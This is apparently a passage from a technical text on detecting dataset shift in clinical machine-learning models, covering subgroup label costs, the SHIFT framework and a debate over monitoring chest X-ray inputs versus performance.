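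Monitoring narrower groups takes many more labels. If each attribute divides patients evenly and independently, a group defined by ten attributes contains about one patient in a thousand. Detecting a rise in its error rate from 5% to 7% would take 820 labels from the group, and therefore about 840,000 overall, even without a correction for multiple tests. The error rate is a single number whatever the dimension of the data, but the total number of labels needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes that define the group.

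In SHIFT, a framework from Singh and colleagues, the operator limits the search by setting a minimum group size and a minimum fall in performance. SHIFT then tests whether any group that large has suffered such a fall, without having to identify every affected patient. It tests separately for harm from covariate shift and harm from concept drift, which helps the operator choose a repair.

If either test raises an alarm, SHIFT looks for a small set of variables that could explain it. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, reaching about a million for 20 variables, so SHIFT examines only a chosen list of candidates. It keeps any candidate that a test cannot rule out, so a small sample can leave many wrong explanations on the list.

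### Whether to monitor inputs when labels are available

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, because investigating benign ones causes delay and expense. Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. A monitor that combined an image embedding with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, although the model's average AUC stayed roughly level.

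Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor indicator of data drift, but this does not show that the drift mattered to the model. A harmless shift would also leave the AUC stable, and Podkopaev and Ramdas would count the lack of an alarm as a success. However, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, a source that Kore and colleagues warn can drift. The AUC was also averaged over 14 findings, which could have hidden a decline in one of them.

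Their own analysis of when input monitoring is useful narrows the disagreement. They accept that it is not needed for safety when labels are prompt and perfect, though it can help explain a fall in performance. Input monitoring contributes to safety when labels are late, when the checked cases may no longer represent the patients, or when software produces the labels.

Input monitoring also misses some shifts. In simulations by Kore and colleagues with 4,000 images per window, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images per window, it missed even large increases in the share of men.

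An input monitor's main advantage is speed, because it can use every input as soon as it arrives. In the department that receives 1,000 images a day and labels 20 of them, the monitor could detect a mean shift of one standard deviation in 1,000 dimensions in about six hours. The radiologists could then label 820 recent images at once to find out whether the error rate had risen from 5% to 7%, instead of waiting 41 days for routine labeling to reach that number.
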